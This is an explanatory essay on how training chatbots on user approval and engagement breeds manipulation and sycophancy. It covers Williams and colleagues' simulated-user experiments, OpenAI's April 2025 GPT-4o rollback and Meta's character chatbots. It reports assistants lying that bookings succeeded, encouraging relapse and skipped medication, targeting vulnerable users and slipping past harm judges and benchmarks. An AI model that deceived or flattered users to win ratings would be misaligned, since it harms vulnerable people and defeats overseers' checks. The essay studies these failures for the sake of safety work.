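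Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, which last only one or two turns. After each reply, a language model takes the user's point of view and rates the reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini does this in the advice setting, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct does it in the other three. The reward uses the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to each rating *k*:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_k$$

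If the model gives probabilities of 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 9, the reward is 7.7.

Real users give feedback only occasionally, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The models were bad at imitating this directly, so Williams and colleagues derived the thumbs from the ratings, counting the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training ignored the other seven-eighths.

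The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), makes the replies in thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in thumbs-down conversations less likely. It suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. The updated assistant then holds new conversations, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising. Williams and colleagues got similar but slower and less reliable results with a method that only imitated the best conversations, so the outcome does not depend on KTO.

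### What the assistant learned

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if an assistant can win their approval by harmful means. In the first experiments, all users were gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared in every setting within a few rounds of training.

In the therapy setting, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin once more before a critic's visit, and the assistant encouraged it. In the booking setting, it told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table, although the reservation system was down. Other replies ignored the error and asked for more details, or suggested that the user might not want to go after all.

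In the advice setting, a simulated transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The assistant played down the danger, the patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the assistant congratulated them. In the politics setting, the assistant agreed enthusiastically with a user who hinted that political violence is sometimes necessary.

The simulated users were much happier with these assistants:

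| Setting | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy, all users gameable | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 |

A developer who watched only the ratings would have considered all four training runs successful. The habits also spread between settings. The assistant trained to give advice began to lie about bookings, although it had never been trained on booking tasks, and its booking rating rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

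Under KTO, new behaviour arises only through chance variation in the assistant's replies, and the original model's replies were almost entirely harmless outside the advice setting. Slightly more indulgent replies were apparently common enough, and rated highly enough, to move the model gradually away from its safety training.

### Singling out 2% of users

Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse, and many would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with users who approved of responsible advice. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend and that the others wanted it to advise against it.

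The assistant also received notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot might keep in its memory. The notes described gameable users as, for example, dependent on the chatbot's advice, and other users as independent.

When 2% of users were gameable, the trained assistant gave harmful replies to those users and appropriate ones to the rest. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife, which differ only in the character traits in the notes. The assistant told the suggestible man to shout more, but it praised the independent one for facing his anger and offered to explore its causes.

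The average ratings show why the assistant had to distinguish between users:

| Training in the therapy setting | Rating by gameable users | Rating by other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| All users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% of users gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

An assistant that encourages everyone's worst impulses gains 4.3 points with each gameable user but loses 5.4 with each of the others, so it scores higher overall than the untrained model only if more than about 55% of users are gameable. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart avoids this trade-off and can gain from a gameable group of any size, as long as that group appears often enough in the training data.

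The accompanying blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that the amount of harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on the share of such users in training. It suggests that their absolute number matters more, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. But judging by the ratings, the assistant trained with 2% gameable users served their wishes less completely than the one trained only on such users (6.5 against 8.6).

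The assistant can identify gameable users even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In further tests, where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the traits that revealed gullibility with a favourite colour. The assistant learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement and users who liked blue would not, and it learned this faster than with the original traits. It could also detect differences in users' opening messages.

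When the openings were identical and there were no notes, the assistant had to judge users from their next message. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Poor information about users therefore does not prevent the harmful behaviour, which also reaches some people who never rewarded it.

Paid raters are a safer source of feedback where manipulation is concerned. An assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. But a user's history contains clues to that user's particular weaknesses. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, although in this case nobody planted it deliberately.

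### Why average scores and standard tests miss it

Suppose 2% of a company's users are gameable and the company looks only at average satisfaction. With the ratings above, that average rises from 6.74 to 7.13. Nearly nine tenths of the increase comes from the other users, who have no reason to complain. Even if every conversation with a gameable user turns harmful, the overall share of harmful conversations rises by only two percentage points. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

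Williams and colleagues also ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how far a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how much more positively the model reviews a text when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each unfinished sentence 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

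| Assistant | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The tests showed some signs of problems in the therapy assistant trained only on gameable users and in the politics assistant. But the assistant that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model on all three tests, and the booking assistant that lied to its users scored exactly the same as the original. The test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour, and they don't involve failed bookings that an assistant could lie about.

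One remedy is to include those clues in the tests. Williams and colleagues asked one trained assistant whether the user should try methamphetamine, and it strongly advised against the drug. When they added two lines describing a user who depended on the chatbot and took its word as truth, it recommended the drug. In the discussion below the blog post, one of the researchers expected that adding such traits to the standard tests would make the scores much worse. However, the developer has to guess the right clue, and few would think to try a favourite colour.

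Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained assistant to reason privately before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely wrote openly about exploiting a weakness. In an extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user, yet only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Training had not involved private reasoning, so the distorted reasoning arose without any reward for it.

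### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public collections of preferred and rejected replies, treating preferred replies as thumbs-up and rejected ones as thumbs-down. This slightly reduced the harm in some settings but did not solve the problem in any, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training data.

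Adding safety data lowered the therapy assistant's scores to 0.06 and 0.24 for sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity, all better than the original model's, but the assistant still behaved harmfully towards gameable users. A developer who ran these tests would have had more confidence in an assistant that still encouraged addicts to relapse.

This is likely because general safety examples teach the model how to behave in conversations like those in the collections. They do little to change its replies to a particular kind of user when thumbs-up from those users directly reward those replies.

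### Filtering with a judge

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and exclude harmful ones from training, whatever the user thought of them. Williams and colleagues tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried counting the rejected conversations as thumbs-down. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the extra thumbs-down did not add up when the two were combined.

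In the therapy and politics settings, the assistant became harmful even though the judge detected most of the harmful conversations. According to the blog post, this happened because users still preferred the more indulgent replies among those that passed the judge's filter. In an invented example, a gambler might give a 4 to a reply that recommends a counsellor, a 5 to one that only sympathises and a 6 to one that promises not to judge. All three could pass the filter, but training on the differences in rating pushes the assistant towards approving of gambling, and it can become more approving than any reply it was trained on.

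In the end, the judge rejected almost all of the therapy conversations. If the share of rejected conversations rises from round to round, a developer has good reason to stop training, even if the conversations that pass look harmless.

The judge had a different weakness in the booking and advice settings, where it often failed to recognise the harm. This happened in the booking setting even though Williams and colleagues let the judge see the error messages and gave it instructions that named hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass mentioned being worried about subtitles, the assistant agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed.

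The filter arguably made this assistant worse, because a customer who is told of an imaginary reservation will find out at the restaurant, while one who is persuaded to stay at home may never realise they were manipulated. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares adding detectors to playing whack-a-mole, since each detector removes one form of manipulation and the unchanged reward encourages a subtler one.

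A listener asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the assistant sometimes named in its reasoning the traits that made a user vulnerable. Leaving these users out might help in the therapy setting but would not help with bookings, where every user is gameable because none can see the error.

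### Were the simulated users too gullible?

One objection is that Williams and colleagues built the result into their simulated users. They told the rating model that certain users wanted encouragement to overspend, and the assistant learned to provide it. The booking tool never worked, and risky decisions in the advice setting always turned out well. The researchers acknowledge that these features are unrealistic. They set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, and left other studies to measure how often it occurs in real use.

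They also point out that the gameable users approved only of encouragement for what they already wanted to do, so the assistant could not win their approval with just any reply. The argument requires only a small minority of users to behave this way.

*PRISM-X* (2026) gives the objection some support. It finds that simulated users are more sycophantic than the models they talk to, while real users are less sycophantic than the models. Simulated users become highly agreeable from their second message and grow more so as the conversation continues, whereas real users' agreement rises gently. This matters less in the therapy experiments, where conversations lasted one turn and the researchers set the users' wishes, but it is a reason not to read the rates of harm as forecasts.

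Evidence from real users shows that the basic weakness exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, often because the assistant had emphatically confirmed what the user already believed.

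In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings would therefore reward some of the same behaviour that the simulated users rewarded. Approval at the time is also a poor guide to how a person will feel later. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. The link between risk and thumbs-up is only a correlation, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

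Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. This is well below 2%, and people in distress do not necessarily reward bad advice. But at 100 million conversations a day, it would be about 300,000 a day. If learning depends on the absolute number of examples rather than their proportion, a large company would have plenty for an assistant to learn from.

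The models were also all small and old by the standards of 2026. Harmful behaviour increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as well as in a Llama model, so it was not limited to one model. But a more capable assistant might hold on to its safety training better, or it might be better at recognising vulnerable users. The conversations were short too. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, but that may be because the method was limited, not because long conversations are safe.

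No one appears to have directly replicated the result on a leading model, but later work has tested related rewards. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation nearly tripled. The models did this despite instructions to remain truthful. The audiences were again simulated, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how real voters or customers would respond.

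Other work uses simulated users who don't want anything harmful. In one experiment in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learns continuously from simulated users who offer only brief, friendly praise and accept refusals without complaint. This design can help separate the effect of approval itself from the effect of users approving of harmful things.

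### Why a more faithful copy would not help

A better simulator might have fixed the flaw that the agent in LOGIGEN exploited, but the booking assistant exploited a weakness that real customers share with simulated ones. Real customers who cannot see the error message will also be pleased to hear that their table is reserved. Likewise, a perfect simulation of a gambler who wants permission to keep gambling will reward the assistant for giving it, because the real gambler would.

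A less faithful simulated user might even train a safer assistant. In one case, the general-purpose models generated objections to a false claim, while MIMESIS generated a thank-you, as the real learner had. Making simulated users wiser than real ones may well be the right thing to do, but the reward then reflects the developer's view of what is good for people rather than what real users would approve of.

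*RLHS* (2025) changes the reward by delaying the feedback. After the user acts on the assistant's advice, a model simulates the outcome, and the user, real or simulated, then gives a rating. For example, a shopper rates the assistant after learning whether the product has the features they wanted. In the booking setting, the couple would give their rating after arriving at the restaurant, so lying would no longer earn a high rating. The nudges would be harder to catch, since someone who stayed at home would never learn that the ticket system had failed. The method also depends on simulating the right consequences far enough ahead. If the simulation ended on the evening when the transplant patient felt wonderful, the advice to skip the medicine would still earn a high rating.

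Simulation is still a good way to find these failures before release, because running the same experiments on real users would have exposed people with addictions to a worse assistant in each round. A developer can include a few vulnerable simulated users, train on their approval and examine their conversations separately from everyone else's. Comparing pairs of users who differ in a single trait, like the two restaurant owners, reveals targeting even when it doesn't show up in the averages. These tests cover only the weaknesses the developer thinks to include, and a simulator built to resemble the average user would probably include very few.

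## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The training reward included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, whereas Williams and colleagues' assistant had learned manipulation from simulated approval.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used by default. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter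 account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

### How the reward tipped towards flattery

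OpenAI first trains its models to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines measures of whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither account explains what the primary signal measured.

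An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose an honest reply about the cereal café scores 0.80 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.60. Half of users would give the honest reply a thumbs-up, and 90% would give the flattering reply one. With a weight of 0.4, the thumbs signal adds 0.20 to the honest reply's score and 0.36 to the flattering reply's. A separate change to memory lets the model tailor its praise, which adds 0.05 to the flattering reply's score. The flattering reply then scores 1.01 and the honest one 1.00, whereas the honest reply would have scored higher with either change alone.

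| Reward | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With the memory change | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| With thumbs | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| With both | 1.00 | 1.01 |

A developer who tested either change alone would find that honesty still scored higher than flattery. With both changes, flattery scores 0.01 higher, and even that small a difference can determine which habit the model learns.

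It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the teams that investigated reached a simpler conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and the signal added in April can't explain that earlier flattery. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic.

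### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk, and its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. A suitable test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

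The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. They could miss a model that tells people their bad ideas are brilliant, because those people aren't malicious and haven't asked for anything forbidden.

Experts also talked to the model, and some felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a clearer warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a channel on the company's chat system to discuss its sycophancy. In either account, the experts' impressions had to be weighed against figures from other people, and the experts could not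 block the release.

The numbers came from A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and the few that scored best for intelligence and safety went to users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its responses and were more likely to return the next day. OpenAI released it because of these results and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

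The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things, and the update had been trained to earn thumbs-up, so the tests were not an independent check even though they involved real people. A good result showed that the training had worked, not that the target was right. Adding participants would only have made the measurement of approval more precise. Picking the most popular of several versions also optimised somewhat further for the same proxy, much like the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied.

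### A wrong target with no simulator involved

Real people, not simulated users, gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tried the model before its release. Training presumably used a reward model to predict ratings for new replies, but the people in the A/B tests liked the update, so prediction errors aren't needed to explain what happened. A perfectly realistic simulator of these users would also have approved of the update.

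If users liked HH in the tests, it is odd that so many complained angrily within two days of the release. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority whose dislike barely affected the average score. Or people may enjoy one warm reply but dislike the fiftieth. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation when it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published no figures that would show which explanation is right.

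### Whether people prefer flattery, and what it does to them

Controlled experiments give better evidence about people's preferences than the incident does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

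The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a past conflict from their own lives. For half of them, the chatbot affirmed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and for the other half it disapproved.

Participants who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a scale from 1 to 7. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The other two experiments used imaginary disputes and found larger effects on judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of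 those who had read an affirming one.

A friendlier style made no significant difference to participants' judgement, so a developer can't remove the effect by making the chatbot sound less warm. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Participants said they would return, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

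Three other teams compared flattery with something milder than disapproval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot about a personal problem, then choose one to continue with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini either no instructions or instructions to put accuracy first, to flatter mildly or to flatter strongly. Participants discussed politics with it (200 people) or got its comments on their emails (198 people). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing or sharing money, sometimes after talking to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to be more sycophantic.

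| Study | Comparison | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming or disapproving | Affirming |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose affirming |
| Naveed and Fain | Default or accuracy first | Default, as more respectful, satisfying and trustworthy |
| Naveed and Fain | Default or extra flattery | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default or extra flattery | Default, as more useful and enjoyable |

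The defaults in the last three rows were already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, for instance, gave 63% more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it. So people seem to like roughly the amount of flattery they are used to, rating a model lower for less flattery but no higher for more. If that is right, training on approval would make an accurate model more flattering, but only up to a point.

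HH won its tests even though many users found it far past that point. Other improvements may partly explain why. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update also improved problem-solving in science and mathematics and the way ChatGPT saved memories. Some people may have preferred HH in spite of its flattery, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish them from people who liked the flattery.

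Ibrahim and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether people tire of flattery. They followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, while a control group had none. Users of the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood, and they consistently found it more helpful than users of the neutral chatbot found theirs. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. The affirming chatbot was an older GPT-4o instructed to agree, and it may have been subtler than HH. Participants received a bonus for completing every session, so the study can't show whether flattery alone would have brought them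 back.

The evidence on harm is more mixed than the evidence on preference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect of the same kind and left decisions no further apart than they were without a chatbot. Experts surveyed for the study had mostly expected AI advice to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Naveed and Fain found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails.

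These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they appear to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one. A chatbot that slants its advice but still supplies some useful facts can easily be better than no adviser and worse than a critical one. The subject probably matters too, since people's self-image is more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a choice of investments.

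### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback.

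In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It says it has changed how it uses feedback but doesn't explain how. It still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

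Return visits share a weakness with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people also intend to come back to a chatbot that wrongly tells them they are right. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure only if people eventually notice the harm. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants did not think less of the affirming chatbot after three weeks.

OpenAI has also faced pressure in the other direction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000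 people, and some of them protested.

Other changes have countered both flattery and attention-seeking. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In March 2026, it reduced teasers at the end of replies, such as "You'll never believe…". In October 2026, the Hungarian site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they are wrong.

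### How sycophantic current models are

Naveed and Fain's tests of GPT-5.4-mini, published in November 2026, show that the problem persists. On a set of questions about language research, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first. In another test, a scripted user repeatedly disputed the model's answers to factual questions. The model's accuracy was 59.6% by default and 81.9% with the instructions. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy considerably with a paragraph of instructions, but users then rate the model lower.

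Studies disagree about whether sycophancy is increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase over time. A Russian article by Gubailovsky, *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, describes a Stanford study that found sycophancy was one of three known weaknesses of language models that had grown worse. Nearly half of the known weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The two studies may well have measured different things, since a model can slant its advice no more than before and still back down more easily in an argument.

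OpenAI's published tests don't settle the question. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's safety report for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it internally. The closest measure in the report is emotional reliance, which OpenAI tests in long conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult. In these tests, 96.1% of the new main model's messages complied with company policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI does not count as significant. On self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which is significant.

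OpenAI saw no such decline in live tests with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. This use of live tests is more defensible than the one in April 2025 because the company was looking for undesirable responses, not only approval. But the simulated conversations deliberately focus on hard cases, which may be too rare in a live test to reveal a change.

### What a thumbs-down is good for

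Users' feedback still has value. OpenAI still finds thumbs ratings often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users notice broken code, ignored instructions and invented facts that no tester thought to look for. They also noticed the update's flattery within two days, after every formal test had missed it.

The August 2026 report contains a good example of how to use such complaints. OpenAI uses them to choose what to check, then judges the answers against outside sources. One of the report's tests of factual accuracy consists of conversations in which users had flagged an error. A grading model with web access checks the new model's answers to the same requests, and the rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower than with the previous default model.

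Using a complaint directly as a reward is riskier than reviewing the conversation first. A user may give a thumbs-down because the assistant got a date wrong or because it correctly told them that their business plan would fail, and training would discourage both replies equally. A developer who reads the conversation, or has a judge check it, can correct the date and keep the warning about the business plan. Praise needs the same scrutiny but seldom gets it, because nobody has a reason to review a conversation when the user is happy.

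## Meta's social chatbots: optimising for how much people talk

OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on what users said they liked, whereas Meta has optimised a series of chatbots for how often users come back and how much they write. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters mainly offer entertainment and company. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight over the following months.

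### Breadth and depth

To test a new version, Meta typically gives it to 10% of users for a week and keeps another 10% on the current one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a person used the chatbot. Engagement depth is the average total use among people who used it at all:

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

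Here *n* is the number of people and *D* the number of days. $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if person *i* used the chatbot on day *d* and 0 otherwise. $S_i$ is the person's total use over the week, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero. The paper does not define use precisely, but gives the number of messages sent as an example of $S_i$.

Suppose four people can use a chatbot for a week. One sends 20 messages every day, one sends 10 messages on a single day, and two never try it. Breadth is 8 days of use out of a possible 28, or 29%, and depth is 150 messages divided by the two people who used it, or 75. If the occasional user stops using it, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 140, although nobody is talking more, so a developer needs both measures.

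Unlike CollabLLM's interactivity rating, breadth and depth record what people do, but they don't show why people keep talking. Twenty messages count the same whether the chatbot is cheering someone up or pressing them to stay after they say goodbye.

### Predicting one action at a time

Meta cannot train directly on breadth or depth, because it knows them only after a live test and cannot tell which replies affected them. Nie and colleagues therefore train models that score single replies. The main one is a preference model, trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. Others are trained on what users did after a reply. Given a conversation and a reply, each predicts whether the user will take one particular action, such as writing again within ten minutes, reacting with a heart or giving a thumbs-up.

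Each of these predictors is a user model limited to a single yes-or-no decision. Like the WildChat simulator, they learn from real people, but they don't write messages. Simulated messages aren't needed because Meta's chatbot is trained on single replies to recorded conversations, much like the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained without a simulator.

Nie and colleagues found the predictors too easy to game to be used for reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also gave thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. The rate of positive reactions also varied with the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a predictor could score well by recognising the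 kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. It could also rate a reply higher because the user had been in a good mood earlier.

Meta still uses predictions of whether users will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help choose training examples. As in best-of-n sampling, it selects the highest-scoring of several replies, then trains the model to imitate that reply if it is good enough. This is a milder form of optimisation, but it still favours replies that keep people writing.

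The companion app Chai had already used a similar method, which Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour, and used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them. In live tests with groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and retention, the share of people who keep using the app, rose by more than 30%.

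### Eight releases and one failure

The table shows how each of Meta's public releases changed engagement compared with the version then in use. The win rates come from the preference model, which compares the new version's replies with the old version's, and 50% means no preference. User traffic means conversations with the public, and internal traffic means conversations with Meta's testers and annotators. Changes marked † could be due to chance.

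| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%† | +3.5%† | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%† | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%† | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%† | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

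Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases raised both breadth and depth. In their detailed results, only six did, because breadth fell slightly with version 8, and only four raised both by more than chance would explain. The best results are still large, at 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Some of the gains came from new features. In version 10, for example, engagement rose mainly because the chatbot could now send pictures without being asked.

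Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, yet people talked to it less. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed it towards replies that the preference model could not judge reliably. This is another example of the over-optimisation curve, with the fall showing up in real users' behaviour.

A second preference model, which reads both replies together, also favoured version 12, in 66.8% of comparisons on user traffic. It was trained on the same preference data as the first, so it was a weak check. On the internal conversations, the old version's replies won most of the comparisons, which was a warning sign. The paper also mentions excessive emojis as a symptom, but its table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, a smaller share than in version 10's.

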